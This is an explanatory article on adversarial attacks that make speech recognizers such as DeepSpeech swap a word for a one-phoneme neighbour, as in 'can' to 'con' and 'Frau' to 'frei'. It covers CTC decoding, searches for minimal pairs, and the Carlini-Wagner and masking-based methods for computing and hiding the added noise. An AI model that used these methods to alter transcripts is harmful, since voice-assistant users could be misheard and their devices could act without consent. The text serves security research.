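# Single-phoneme word substitutions in adversarial attacks on speech recognition

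## Phonemes, minimal pairs and how a speech recognizer chooses words

Automatic speech recognition programs, called recognizers here, convert recorded speech into text for dictation software, captions and voice assistants. They sometimes replace a spoken word with another real word that differs from it by a single speech sound, for example by transcribing "can" as "con". Such errors happen by themselves, but an attacker can also cause them by adding specially computed noise to the recording. The noise changes the transcript and is meant to leave the word sounding the same to a human listener. Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, ran attacks of this kind in English and German. The "can" example is theirs, and their German example is "Frau" (woman) turning into "frei" (free).

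The error is in the sound, but the attacked recognizer works with letters, and this mismatch is important.

### Phonemes and letters

A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another in a language. English "cell" and "set" differ only in their final phonemes, /l/ and /t/ (linguists write phonemes between slashes). German "Tisch" (table) and "Fisch" (fish) differ only in their first. A phoneme covers a range of sounds that speakers treat as the same. The /k/ in "kit" comes with a puff of air and the /k/ in "skill" does not, but a speaker who swapped them would sound odd without changing either word.

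A minimal pair is two words of one language that differ in exactly one phoneme, such as "cell" and "set" in English or "Tisch" and "Fisch" in German. Whether two words form a minimal pair depends on the speaker. In some American accents, "bag" and "beg" sound the same. Speakers also often weaken the vowel in "can" in running speech, making it noticeably different from the dictionary pronunciation, so "can" and "con" are a clean pair only when "can" is stressed.

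Phonemes are either consonants, made by narrowing or closing the vocal tract, or vowels, made with the tract open. Linguists further divide vowels by whether their quality stays constant.

| Class | Definition | English pair | German pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant | A sound made by obstructing the breath | pat / bat | Tisch (table) / Fisch (fish) |
| Monophthong | A vowel of steady quality | can / con | Tanne (fir tree) / Tonne (barrel) |
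| Diphthong | A vowel that glides from one quality to another within a syllable | how / high | Frau (woman) / frei (free) |

In every pair in the table, the two phonemes that differ belong to the same class (consonant, monophthong or diphthong). Markert and colleagues used only such same-class substitutions in their experiment.

The number of phonemes that differ between two words can be different from the number of letters. "Frau" to "frei" changes one phoneme but two letters, because "au" and "ei" each spell a single diphthong. The English pair "how" and "high" has the same vowel change, with three letters replacing two. "Tough" and "though" differ by only one letter but have no phonemes in common. Some linguists analyse a diphthong as a short vowel plus a glide like the "y" of "yes" or the "w" of "we". Under that analysis, "Frau" and "frei" still differ by one unit, because both diphthongs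 start with the same vowel. Markert and colleagues point out that the spelling of an unfamiliar German word is fairly clear from its sound, which is not true of English.

### From sound to letters

*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) presented a recognizer, built at Baidu, that converts audio directly to letters. It needs no pronouncing dictionary, "nor even the concept of a 'phoneme.'" Mozilla later released its own open-source version, DeepSpeech, which Markert and colleagues attacked.

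Suppose a speaker says "can" to DeepSpeech. The recording is a list of numbers, 16,000 for each second of sound. DeepSpeech first cuts this list into short frames, 50 per second according to *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), so a "can" that lasts 0.3 seconds fills 15 frames. For each frame, it then computes acoustic features, a much shorter list of numbers that describes how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies.

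The features go into a neural network. In the later version that *Effects of Layer Freezing on Transferring a Speech Recognition System* (2021) describes, the network has six layers. The fourth is recurrent, meaning that it carries information from frame to frame, so the output for a vowel can depend on the sounds around it. For every frame, the last layer produces a probability for each character in the language's alphabet. For English, these are the 26 letters, the space and the apostrophe, plus an extra symbol, the blank, which means "no letter here". In the frames that cover the vowel of "can", a well-trained network puts most of the probability on "a" and perhaps some on "o".

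That leaves 15 frames for a three-letter word, and nothing marks which frames belong to which letter. The standard solution is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves, Fernández and colleagues introduced in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2006). CTC considers every possible path, where a path assigns one symbol to each frame, and turns each path into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, the seven-frame paths "cc-aa-n" and "-caann-" both become "can". The blank also preserves double letters. The path "hel-lo" becomes "hello", but without a blank between the two l's, the path "hello" becomes "helo".

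The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, and the probability of a text is the sum over all the paths that collapse to it:

p(π | x) = y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … · y_T(π_T)

p(l | x) = Σ p(π | x), summed over all paths π with B(π) = l

Here x is the sequence of features, T is the number of frames, y_t(k) is the probability of symbol k at frame t, B is the collapsing rule and l is the text. The CTC loss is −log p(l | x), which decreases as the text becomes more probable. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss for the correct transcripts. An attacker can instead keep the network fixed and adjust the recording to lower the loss for a text of the attacker's choosing.

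The sum for "can" in 15 frames has 18,564 terms, one for each path that leads to the word. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives the formula for this count, which applies to words without double letters. A computer does not have to list every path, because two paths that have produced the same output by the same frame can share the rest of the calculation.

The first formula multiplies the frames together, which assumes that, given the recording, the symbol at one frame does not depend on the symbols at the others. In an invented example, the network gives "fr" a probability of 1, the next letter as "a" with probability 0.6 or "e" with 0.4, and the last as "u" with 0.6 or "i" with 0.4. Ignoring the detail of the frames, "frau" then gets 0.36, "frai" and "freu" get 0.24 each, and "frei" gets 0.16. "Frai" is not a German word, though it would be pronounced exactly like "frei", and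 "freu" is a form of the verb "freuen", to be glad. Changing the one phoneme that separates "frau" from "frei" therefore requires two letters to change together, and nothing in CTC itself links them. The network can partly compensate, because both sets of probabilities come from the same audio and the same recurrent layer. Still, Hannun notes that CTC recognizers learn the regularities of text much less well than models in which each output depends on the earlier ones.

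### From letters to words

On its own, the network makes spelling errors like those of a person writing by ear. Hannun and colleagues report "bostin" for "boston", and "arther n tickets for the game" for "are there any tickets for the game". Many of these errors involve words that are rare or absent in the training recordings.

Their remedy was a language model, a component that scores how probable a sequence of words is, apart from the sound. They used an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the few words before it. Such a model needs only text, and text is far easier to come by than transcribed speech: theirs learned from 220 million phrases and covered 495,000 words, while their speech collections held up to 3 million utterances. The program that combines the two sources, the decoder, looks for the text c with the highest score

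Q(c) = log P(c | x) + α · log P_lm(c) + β · word_count(c)

The first term is the acoustic score from the network. The second is the language-model score, and α sets how much it counts. The third is a bonus for each word. Every additional word lowers the language-model score because its probability is below one, so without the bonus the decoder would tend to choose texts with too few words. Developers choose α and β by trying values on speech set aside for this purpose. There are far too many possible texts to score them all, so the decoder runs a beam search, which builds transcripts piece by piece and keeps only the most promising ones at each step, typically 1,000 to 8,000 in Deep Speech.

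The two phrases in a minimal pair such as "yes we can" and "yes we con" have the same number of words, so the β term cancels and only the acoustic and language model scores affect the choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network gives "con" twice the probability of "can", while the language model gives "can" a hundred times the probability of "con" after "yes we". In natural logarithms, that is 0.69 in favour of "con" against 4.6 · α in favour of "can", so the recognizer chooses "can" for any α above about 0.15. The same audio can therefore be transcribed as different words in different sentences, and an attacker who wants "con" has to shift the acoustic score enough to outweigh the language model.

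However, a language model with a fixed vocabulary assigns almost no probability to "cen", which isn't a word, and some to "con", which is a real word but an unlikely one. It therefore corrects many misspellings, and the errors that remain tend to be real words.

This design makes it easy to separate the evidence from the sound from the evidence about likely wording. Zenkel, Sanabria and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Decoding Strategies for CTC Acoustic Models*, list this separation as one of the advantages of CTC. DeepSpeech's language model is optional, as Mozilla's *CTC beam search decoder* documentation explains, so a researcher can remove it and see what the network transcribes from the sound alone. NVIDIA's *ASR language modeling and customization* gives nearly the same scoring rule for a newer toolkit. Other recognizers build knowledge of likely text into the network itself,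 which makes the effects of sound and wording harder to separate.

### Attacks and ordinary errors

An adversarial example is a recording deliberately altered to make a speech recognizer err, usually with little change to what people hear. If x is the original recording, δ the added signal and C(x) the transcript of x, an untargeted attack succeeds when C(x + δ) differs from C(x) in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only when C(x + δ) equals a text the attacker chose in advance. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, because merely causing a misspelling in the transcript of "test sentence" is of little use to an adversary. They counted their own targeted attacks as successful only when the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly.

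Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and all its parameters, and can calculate how a small change anywhere in the recording would affect the CTC loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the two separately in its classification of attacks on machine learning. Markert and colleagues' attacks are targeted and white-box.

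When an attack "changes a phoneme", the change is in the text. The attacker picks "con" as the target and computes a noise that leads the recognizer there, and at no point does anyone take out the vowel of "can" and put in another. If someone did splice in the vowel of "con", listeners would hear "con" and the recognizer would be right to write it. Three quite different events can thus leave the same word on the page:

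| Event | Speaker says | Recording | Listener hears | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken change | con | unaltered | con | con |
| Mishearing | can | unaltered | can | con |
| Adversarial alteration | can | altered | can | con |

The transcript alone is not enough to tell them apart; someone has to listen to the original recording. In the bottom row, the "can" under "Listener hears" is what the attacker intends. Listeners may hear something else, so researchers have to check. Markert and colleagues note that the noise from Carlini and Wagner's method was audible in many cases, although a listener can notice noise and still make out the right word. An attacker who knows that a recognizer regularly mistakes one word for another can also exploit that error without altering any audio.

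Carlini and Wagner's "sentense" is a weak result for an attacker partly because any spelling check would flag it. "Con" would pass, but whether the sentence around it makes sense depends on luck or careful choice. Changing "Die Tonne steht im Hof" (the barrel is in the yard) to "Die Tanne steht im Hof" (the fir tree is in the yard) leaves no visible error, but changing "Die Frau kommt" (the woman is coming) to "Die frei kommt" produces one that a German reader would notice immediately. Markert and colleagues required each changed word to be a meaningful one that occurs in the training data, which gets it past a spelling check but does not guarantee that the sentence makes sense. A voice assistant may act on an error before anyone can notice it. If it transcribes "call Dan" as "call Don" and has a number for Don, it can place the call before anyone has read the transcript.

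## Finding real words one phoneme apart in English and German

An attacker who wants a wrong transcript to pass a spelling check needs real words that differ by one phoneme from the word in the recording. Markert and colleagues constructed the target phrases for their phoneme experiment by hand, but a program can find such words almost instantly using a pronouncing dictionary, which lists words with their phoneme sequences. Psychologists run a similar search to study how people recognize words.

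### The search

Besides the dictionary, the program needs a list of the language's phonemes, with a label that marks each one as a consonant, a monophthong or a diphthong. It then works through the word from left to right:

1. It looks up the word's phoneme sequence.
2. It opens the first position and tries every other phoneme of the same class there.
3. After each replacement, it checks whether the dictionary has an entry with the new sequence, and keeps every word that does.
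4. It restores the original phoneme and moves on to the next position, until it reaches the end of the word.

In symbols, where D is the dictionary and φ(w) is the phoneme sequence of the word w, the search returns

N(w) = { v in D : φ(v) and φ(w) are equally long and differ at exactly one position, where both have phonemes of the same class }

The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a common choice for American English, has over 134,000 entries and uses 39 phonemes (24 consonants, 10 monophthongs and 5 diphthongs). For a word like "can", with a consonant on either side of a monophthong, the program tries 23 + 9 + 23 = 55 sequences. Without the class rule, it would try 38 at each of the three positions, or 114 in total.

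To find every pair in the dictionary at once, the program files each word under patterns that have one phoneme missing. "Can" goes under _ AE N, K _ N and K AE _, while "con" goes under _ AA N, K _ N and K AA _. Both words are filed under K _ N, so they can differ only in the vowel. This avoids comparing each entry with every other, which would take about nine billion comparisons.

Many of the words this search produces are useless as targets, and filters remove most of them. One filter is the recognizer's vocabulary, since its language model nearly rules out words it lacks. Another is word frequency, since a rare word starts with a low language-model score in almost every context.

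The third filter puts each candidate into the original sentence and uses a language model to score how well it fits. Pairs from the same part of speech score highest. "She walks home" becomes "she walked home" when /t/ replaces /s/, and "Das ist mein Auto" (that is my car) becomes "Das ist kein Auto" (that is not a car) when /k/ replaces /m/. Grammatical gender makes this filter stricter in German. "Maus" (mouse) and "Mais" (maize) differ only in their diphthong, but "Mais" takes the article "der", so the substitution turns "die Maus" into the ungrammatical "die Mais".

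### "Can" and its neighbours

The CMU dictionary writes "can" as K AE N. kmaclean (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, gives a key to these symbols for VoxForge, a project that collects speech recordings for open-source recognizers: AE is the vowel of "at", AA that of "odd", and so on. Opening the vowel position gives these results, among others:

| New vowel | Class | Sequence | Word | Class rule |
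|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA (odd) | Monophthong | K AA N | con | Passes |
| IH (it) | Monophthong | K IH N | kin | Passes |
| IY (eat) | Monophthong | K IY N | keen | Passes |
| EY (ate) | Diphthong | K EY N | cane | Fails |
| OW (oat) | Diphthong | K OW N | cone | Fails |
| OY (toy) | Diphthong | K OY N | coin | Fails |

"Cane", "cone" and "coin" each form a minimal pair with "can", and only the class rule excludes them. The rule also depends on accent. Many Scottish speakers pronounce "cane" and "cone" with steady vowels, so for them the rule would allow both words. Some other sequences are not English words, such as K UH N, with the vowel of "hood".

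Replacing a consonant gives more words. Replacing the K gives "ban", "fan", "man", "pan", "ran", "tan", "van" and "than", and replacing the N gives "cab", "cad", "calf", "cap", "cash", "cat" and "catch".

Few of these words pass the sentence filter when "can" is a verb. In "yes we can", for example, "con", "kin" and "keen" make no sense. More words fit when "can" is a noun. "He dropped the can" could become "he dropped the cat" or "he dropped the cap".

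The dictionary has a second entry for "can", K AH N, for the weak form that people use in running speech. Starting from this entry leaves the vowel results nearly the same, since AH is also a monophthong, but it completely changes the consonant results. The program now returns "run", "sun", "come" and "cut". These matches arise partly because the CMU symbols use AH both for the full vowel of "hut" and for the short, indistinct vowel of an unstressed syllable. A speaker who says "yes we c'n" does not produce the vowel of "sun".

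### "Frau" and its neighbours

"Frau" has three phonemes, /f/, /ʁ/ and /aʊ/, where /ʁ/ is the German "r". German has three main diphthongs, /aʊ/ as in "Frau", /aɪ/ as in "frei" and /ɔʏ/ as in "neu" (new), besides a few in loanwords and exclamations such as "pfui". Replacing the /aʊ/ in "Frau" with either of the other two main diphthongs produces a real word, "frei" or "freu" (from "freuen", to be glad).

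"Froh" (glad) and "früh" (early) also differ from "Frau" only in the vowel. They fail the class rule because their vowels, /oː/ and /yː/, are long monophthongs (ː marks length), though they would pass as a pair with each other. "Grau" (grey) and "flau" (faint, queasy) keep the diphthong of "Frau" but change a consonant: "grau" replaces /f/ with /g/, and "flau" replaces /ʁ/ with /l/. "Rau" (rough) is also one phoneme away, but it is formed by deleting /f/, so a search limited to substitutions won't find it.

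Of these words, only "Frau" is a noun, so the others don't fit grammatically in most sentences that contain it. The change can go unnoticed only if the sentence allows both a noun and an adjective in the same place, as when "Sie ist Frau" (she is a woman) becomes "Sie ist frei" (she is free).

Dictionaries can write the same sound differently, which causes a practical problem when combining them. *"Frau" meaning in German*, which the website Kaikki takes from Wiktionary, puts a small arc under the second half of the diphthong to mark it as part of the same syllable. Verbformen's *Declension and comparison German adjective flau* writes the same diphthong without the arc. A program that compares the symbols literally would count the two as different phonemes and miss that "Frau" and "flau" are one phoneme apart.

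The German "ch" can cause the same kind of miss. "Auch" (also) and "euch" (you, plural) differ in one phoneme, the diphthong. Germans pronounce "ch" further back in the mouth after "au" than after "eu", and dictionaries usually write the two pronunciations with separate symbols. Most linguists treat them as one phoneme, because the neighbouring vowel largely determines which one a speaker uses. A program that treats each symbol as a separate phoneme finds two differences between "auch" and "euch" and drops the pair.

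### Errors and choices in dictionaries

Any mistake in the dictionary carries over into the search results. Carnegie Mellon University does not guarantee the accuracy of its *CMU US English Dictionary* and warns users to expect "errors, omissions and inconsistencies". The dictionary also lists many surnames, so a search for "con" brings up "Kahn" and "Khan", which have the same phonemes. A recognizer may well have these names in its vocabulary, but a researcher who wants only ordinary words has to remove them.

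The dictionary lists only one pronunciation for most words, although speakers vary far more than that. According to NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, an older release gave one pronunciation for 119,400 of its 127,069 words (about 94 per cent), two for 6,830 and three or more for 839.

Whether a pair passes the class rule sometimes depends on how the lexicographer chose to transcribe a vowel. LDC's *TIMIT Lexicon Documentation* (1990) describes a 6,229-entry lexicon for TIMIT, a collection of recorded American English sentences. Transcribers often write the vowel of "for" and "more" as either the diphthong OW or the monophthong AO. This lexicon uses AO, which makes "more" and "mar" a same-class pair, but they would not be one if it used OW.

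LDC also preferred full vowels to weak ones where a word allows both, so its entry for "accept" begins with the vowel of "at". A search based on full vowels can treat "accept" and "except" as a minimal pair, even though many people pronounce them alike in ordinary speech and the two can be confused without an attack.

### How many neighbours words have

*CLEARPOND* (Marian, Bartolotti and colleagues, 2012) counts neighbours in English, German and three other languages. It defines a phonological neighbour as any word made by changing, adding or removing one phoneme. This is broader than the class rule, so "can" also has the neighbours "cane", "scan", "an" and "can't".

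They took their words from film and television subtitles, keeping only those that occur at least 0.34 times per million. This left 27,751 words in English and 45,027 in German. A larger vocabulary gives every word more chances of having a neighbour, so they limited each language to its 27,751 most frequent words. They generated pronunciations with eSpeak, a text-to-speech program, and checked them against existing dictionaries. The neighbour counts from the two sources correlated at 0.97 for English and 0.93 for German.

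| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in phonemes | 6.09 | 7.14 |
| Average number of phonological neighbours | 5.49 | 3.02 |
| Words with at least one phonological neighbour | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| Average length in letters | 7.26 | 8.25 |
| Average number of spelling neighbours | 2.83 | 1.97 |

An average English word has nearly twice as many phonological neighbours as an average German word. Almost a third of English words and more than a third of German words have none, so a one-phoneme attack cannot turn them into another real word in this vocabulary. The class rule would leave even fewer neighbours, while the much larger vocabulary of a recognizer such as Deep Speech raises the counts. According to *The UCI Phonotactic Calculator* (2025), which describes a newer tool, CLEARPOND can also count neighbours within a word list that the user supplies, which would allow a count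 for a particular recognizer.

Short words tend to have many more neighbours than long words, which the averages don't show. "Cat", for example, has dozens of neighbours, while "catapult" has hardly any. In *Universal Features in Phonological Neighbor Networks*, Brown, Allopenna and colleagues (2018) linked every pair of neighbours among the CLEARPOND words. In all five languages, one-syllable words had more neighbours than longer words. Almost all the one-syllable words formed a single connected network, in which two words were on average about five one-phoneme steps apart. Longer words formed many small, separate groups.

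The reason is that the number of possible phoneme sequences grows much faster with length than the number of real words. With k phonemes, there are kⁿ sequences of length n, and n(k − 1) of them differ from a given word at one position. If W of the kⁿ sequences are real words and they are scattered at random, the expected number of substitution neighbours is

n(k − 1) · W / kⁿ

Longer words generally have fewer neighbours, which are real words that differ from them by one phoneme. If a language had 39 phonemes, 2,000 three-phoneme words and 5,000 six-phoneme words, and its words were random sequences, a three-phoneme word would have 114 possible substitutions among 59,319 sequences, and 3.8 of them should be real words. A six-phoneme word would have 228 possible substitutions, but there would be about 3.5 billion sequences, so the expected number of real words would be only 0.0003. Real words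 are far from random. They share syllables and endings, which is why long words such as "walking" and "talking" do have neighbours.

Word length also explains much of the gap between English and German. Brown and colleagues tested this by replacing each language's words with random strings of phonemes. The simplest version that worked well kept only the number of words, their lengths and the frequency of each phoneme. Most of its "words" were unpronounceable, but the networks closely resembled the real ones, and the languages fell into the same groups, with English near French, German near Dutch, and Spanish on its own. When they raised the average length of the strings by about half, the network shrank sharply.

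This is good evidence that length matters more than any special property of English sounds, although length does not explain everything. The random model fitted English worst of the five languages, producing words with fewer neighbours than real English words have. Brown and colleagues attribute the shortfall to things the model leaves out, such as inflected forms like "walk", "walks" and "walked", which are neighbours of one another.

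German words are longer partly because German writes compounds as single words. "Haustür" (front door) is one dictionary entry, while its English translation is two words, each with its own neighbours. Changing one phoneme in a compound usually produces a string that no dictionary lists, as when "Tischdecke" (tablecloth) becomes "Fischdecke" (fish blanket).

An attacker can therefore find targets most easily for short words, which include many of the most common words. Brown and colleagues also found that neighbours tend to have similar frequencies, but the effect was weak. On a scale where 0 means no such tendency and 1 means a perfect match, it was 0.1 in English and no more than 0.24 in any of the five languages. Common words still have many rare neighbours, so the frequency filter is still needed.

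Psychologists count neighbours because a word with many frequently used neighbours is harder for people to recognize. A well-known measure divides the frequency of a word by the total frequency of its neighbours. Brown and colleagues report that this ratio accounts for 10 to 27 per cent of the variation in how quickly people respond to a spoken word, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for the word's own frequency.

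### Which contrasts separate the most words

Unlike neighbour counts, which describe individual words, functional load describes how much a contrast between two phonemes helps distinguish words. The simplest measure is the number of minimal pairs that depend on the contrast. In American English, the contrast between AE and AA distinguishes many pairs, including "can" and "con", "cat" and "cot", "map" and "mop", and "hat" and "hot". The contrast between the two "th" sounds distinguishes very few, among them "thigh" and "thy".

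Counting pairs ignores how often people use the words. The linguist Charles Hockett therefore proposed a measure based on information theory in 1955. In its usual form, it compares the language L with an imagined version L* in which the two phonemes have merged:

FL = (H(L) − H(L*)) / H(L)

H is entropy, the average amount of information in a word, calculated as −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the probability of each distinct word form. Suppose a language has only the words "pat", "bat", "pin" and "bin", all equally common. Its entropy is 2 bits. If /p/ and /b/ merge, "pat" and "bat" become one form and "pin" and "bin" another, so the entropy falls to 1 bit and the functional load of the contrast is 0.5. If the two vowels merge instead, all four words remain distinct, because "pat" and "bat" end in /t/ while "pin" and "bin" end in /n/. The vowel contrast therefore has a load of zero, although both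 vowels are common.

The same calculation also depends on how often each word occurs. Merging two equally common words loses 1 bit each time one of them occurs. If one word accounts for 99 per cent of the occurrences, the loss is only 0.08 bits, because a listener who always guessed that word would nearly always be right.

A contrast with a high load gives an attacker many pairs to choose from, and Hockett's measure gives more weight to contrasts between words that are both common. Neither measure accounts for how similar the sounds are. The search above also treats a change from /p/ to /b/ the same as a change from /p/ to /m/. Researchers looking for words that falsely wake smart speakers use weighted distances for this reason.

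The contrast between voiced and voiceless consonants distinguishes fewer words in German than in English. Speakers normally vibrate their vocal folds to make voiced consonants, such as /b/, /d/ and /g/, but not to make their voiceless partners, /p/, /t/ and /k/. At the end of a word or syllable, German speakers replace a voiced consonant with its voiceless partner, which linguists call final devoicing. "Rad" (wheel) and "Rat" (advice) therefore both end in /t/ and sound alike. The consonants still differ in the plurals, where "Räder" has a /d/ and "Räte" has a /t/.

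English distinguishes words that differ only in the voicing of their final consonant, such as "bad" and "bat" or "cab" and "cap". A search of German words finds no such pairs at the ends of words, but it does find them inside words, as in "leiden" (to suffer) and "leiten" (to lead). "Rad" (wheel) and "Rat" (advice) are homophones rather than a minimal pair, so a recognizer has to use the surrounding words to choose between them, and an attacker who wants to swap them has no phoneme to change.

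### Distance in letters and distance in phonemes

"Rad" and "Rat" differ in one letter and no phonemes. The distance between two words in letters, meaning the least number of letters that one must replace, add or remove to turn one into the other, can be smaller or larger than the distance in phonemes:

| Pair | Letters | Phonemes |
|---|---|---|
| see / sea | 1 | 0 |
| Rad (wheel) / Rat (advice) | 1 | 0 |
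| Staat (state) / Stadt (city) | 1 | 1 |
| can / keen | 3 | 1 |
| Tisch (table) / Tipp (hint) | 3 | 1 |
| comb / tomb | 1 | 2 |

Even when the spelling and phoneme distances are both 1, the sound may not change where the spelling does. "Staat" has an "a" where "Stadt" has a "d", but the words differ in sound only in the length of the vowel. "Tisch" and "Tipp" differ by one phoneme but are far apart in spelling because the final consonant of "Tisch" is written with three letters, "sch".

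A search by letters would miss "keen" as a neighbour of "can" and wrongly accept "tomb" as a neighbour of "comb". The risk is greater in English than in German, because in English "c" and "k" can stand for the same sound and "g" for two different ones. This is consistent with counts by Marian and colleagues, in which English words have 1.9 times as many phonological neighbours as spelling neighbours, German words 1.5 times and Spanish words, whose spelling follows sound very closely, 1.2 times. The ratio is only a rough guide to how closely spelling follows sound, because word length and words that sound alike also affect it. German spelling is not simple either. Duden's pronouncing dictionary, *Das Aussprachewörterbuch* (2023), devotes about fifty pages to the correspondences between sounds and letters.

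DeepSpeech outputs letters, so two targets that are equally close in sound can require different changes to its output. Changing "can" to "con" replaces one letter, while changing it to "keen" replaces two and adds another. The dictionary search ranks both words as one phoneme away, so an attacker cannot use it to predict which one will be easier to make DeepSpeech output.

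## The 2021 experiment that turned Frau into frei and can into con

Markert and colleagues tested whether a German recognizer is easier to attack than an English one. They ran the same attacks on a DeepSpeech model for each language and recorded how much computation each attack took and how loud its noise was. Four of their five experiments replaced, lengthened, shortened or negated whole phrases, and the fifth changed one phoneme in one word. The German model was mostly easier to fool in the phrase experiments, at least before the attack tried to hide its noise, but the English model was easier to fool in the phoneme experiment.

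The work grew out of a master's thesis, Mirdita's *Language Dependencies in Generating Audio Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which Markert supervised at the Technical University of Munich. Markert and colleagues presented the work in 2021 at SPSC, a symposium on security and privacy in speech communication. The university's page on the thesis summarizes the project in a few sentences and includes no measurements.

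### The two recognizers

Markert and colleagues used DeepSpeech 0.4.1 for both languages. For English, they downloaded Mozilla's pretrained model. For German, they trained their own on two collections of read speech, Voxforge and Tuda-De, using settings that Agarwal and Zesch published in 2019.

| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Speech used for training | 1,000 hours | 35 + 127 hours |
| What the speakers read | Audiobooks | Wikipedia articles and European Parliament records |
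| Word error rate | 8.26% | 15.1% |
| Text behind the language model | 220 million sentences | 8 million sentences |

The word error rate is the number of words a recognizer replaces, drops or wrongly adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The German rate comes from Agarwal and Zesch. Markert and colleagues reused their settings but give no error rate for the model they trained and attacked. Mozilla measured the English rate on different recordings, of clean audiobook speech, so easier test material could explain part of the gap.

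The English figures are doubtful too. Besides audiobooks, the training data for version 0.4.1 included Fisher and Switchboard, two collections of telephone conversations, and an early part of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings. Mozilla's *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate* mentions paying for Fisher and Switchboard. With these additions, the English model had even more speech to learn from than the table suggests. The figure of 220 million sentences matches the one Hannun and colleagues gave in 2014 for Baidu's original system, so it may not describe Mozilla's language model.

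### How the attack computes its noise

The basic attack is the one by Carlini and Wagner. The attacker has a recording x and a target text t, and wants the quietest added signal δ that makes the recognizer output exactly t. A computer can't easily search for this directly, because the transcript changes in jumps. Most small changes to the recording leave it as it was and give no hint about which direction would help. The CTC loss changes smoothly, so Carlini and Wagner use it as a guide and look for the δ that minimizes

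|δ|² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), while dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

The first term is the energy of the noise. The constant c sets how much the CTC loss counts against it, and τ is a cap on loudness. The loudness measure compares the highest peak of the noise with the highest peak of the recording:

dB_x(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δ| / max |x|)

At −20 dB, the noise peaks at a tenth of the height of the speech, and at −40 dB at a hundredth.

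The program runs the altered recording through the network, then works backwards through the network and the calculation of acoustic features to find how a small change to each of the recording's 16,000 numbers per second would affect the total. It adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. One large step does not work, because the loss soon stops falling. Once the transcript matches the target, the program lowers the cap and looks for a quieter noise.

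Carlini and Wagner tried ten targets on each of 100 recordings, and every attack succeeded. The noise averaged −31 dB relative to the speech, or about a thirty-fifth of its amplitude. Each additional letter in the target made the noise about 0.1 dB louder, while longer recordings were easier to attack. They suggest that a longer recording contains more sounds, so the attacker can keep those that fit the target and suppress the rest. By this reasoning, a target one phoneme away should be among the easiest, since nearly every sound it needs is already there. An earlier attack called Houdini worked only with targets that sounded similar to the original.

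Adding a little random noise to the altered recordings destroyed the effect, and so did playing them through a loudspeaker and picking them up with a microphone. The attack therefore worked only on files passed directly to the recognizer.

### Hiding the noise from listeners

A cap on the peak of the noise does not account for how people hear. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, criticize Carlini and Wagner for borrowing this limit from attacks on images. A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. For example, a 60 dB tone at 1,000 hertz raises the level at which other tones near that frequency become audible. MP3 compression uses masking to remove inaudible sound, and an attacker can use it to hide added noise from listeners.

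Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, developed an attack with two stages. The first stage finds a small noise that produces the target text, much as Carlini and Wagner do. The second stage calculates the masking threshold θ(k) of the original recording, which is the level below which a sound at frequency k is inaudible. It then reshapes the noise to minimize

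loss for the target text + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

where p(k) is the level of the noise at frequency k. The term after α is zero wherever the noise is below the threshold, so the noise can be strong at frequencies where the speech covers it. The program raises α, and with it the emphasis on hiding, as long as the recording still produces the target text. When the attack fails, it lowers α. (The decoder's weight for the language model is also called α but has nothing to do with this one.)

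Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners online, who reported noise in 23 per cent of the masked recordings, compared with 19 per cent of unaltered ones and 66 per cent of those made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When they heard a masked recording next to the original, they picked the original as more natural 66 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The masked noise was therefore hard to notice but not completely inaudible. The attack failed in every test that simulated a room's echoes. A version designed to survive the echoes worked about half the time, but listeners heard noise in 83 per cent of those recordings.

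These results are for Lingvo, a Google recognizer whose design differs from DeepSpeech's. Markert and colleagues rewrote the attack for DeepSpeech and left out the simulated rooms. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* has since used a more detailed model of masking than Qin and colleagues did.

### The one-phoneme experiment

For the fifth experiment, Markert and colleagues constructed seven attacks for each class of phoneme (monophthongs, diphthongs and consonants) in each language, 42 in total. Each target replaced a phoneme with another of the same class to form a meaningful word from the training data. The paper gives only two word pairs, "Frau" to "frei" and "can" to "con".

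Restricting the targets to known words makes them easier to reach, because both the network and the language model do worse on unfamiliar ones. In an invented example, the language model gives "can" 100 times the probability of "con" and a billion times the probability of the non-word "cen". If the decoder gives the language model a weight of 0.5, the acoustic score must be more than 10 times higher for "con" than for "can", but more than 30,000 times higher for "cen" than for "can".

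It is unclear whether the experiment used the language model. Carlini and Wagner's public attack code for version 0.4.1, which Markert and colleagues cite, loads the trained network but no language model. If they used this code to count successes, a success means only that the network transcribed the word as "con" without the language model. With the language model, the recognizer might still have produced "can".

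Markert and colleagues report that the English model took less effort to fool than the German one. They give no success rates, effort measurements or loudness figures for this experiment, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was or whether all three classes showed it.

They also ran no significance test because they considered the sample too small, but seven attacks per class would have been enough to detect a very large difference. If all seven English attacks in a class had needed fewer rounds than all seven German ones, a test that compares ranks would have given a p-value of about 0.0006. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if language had no effect. Seven attacks provide much less information about success rates. Even if all seven succeed, the true success rate could be as low as 65 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

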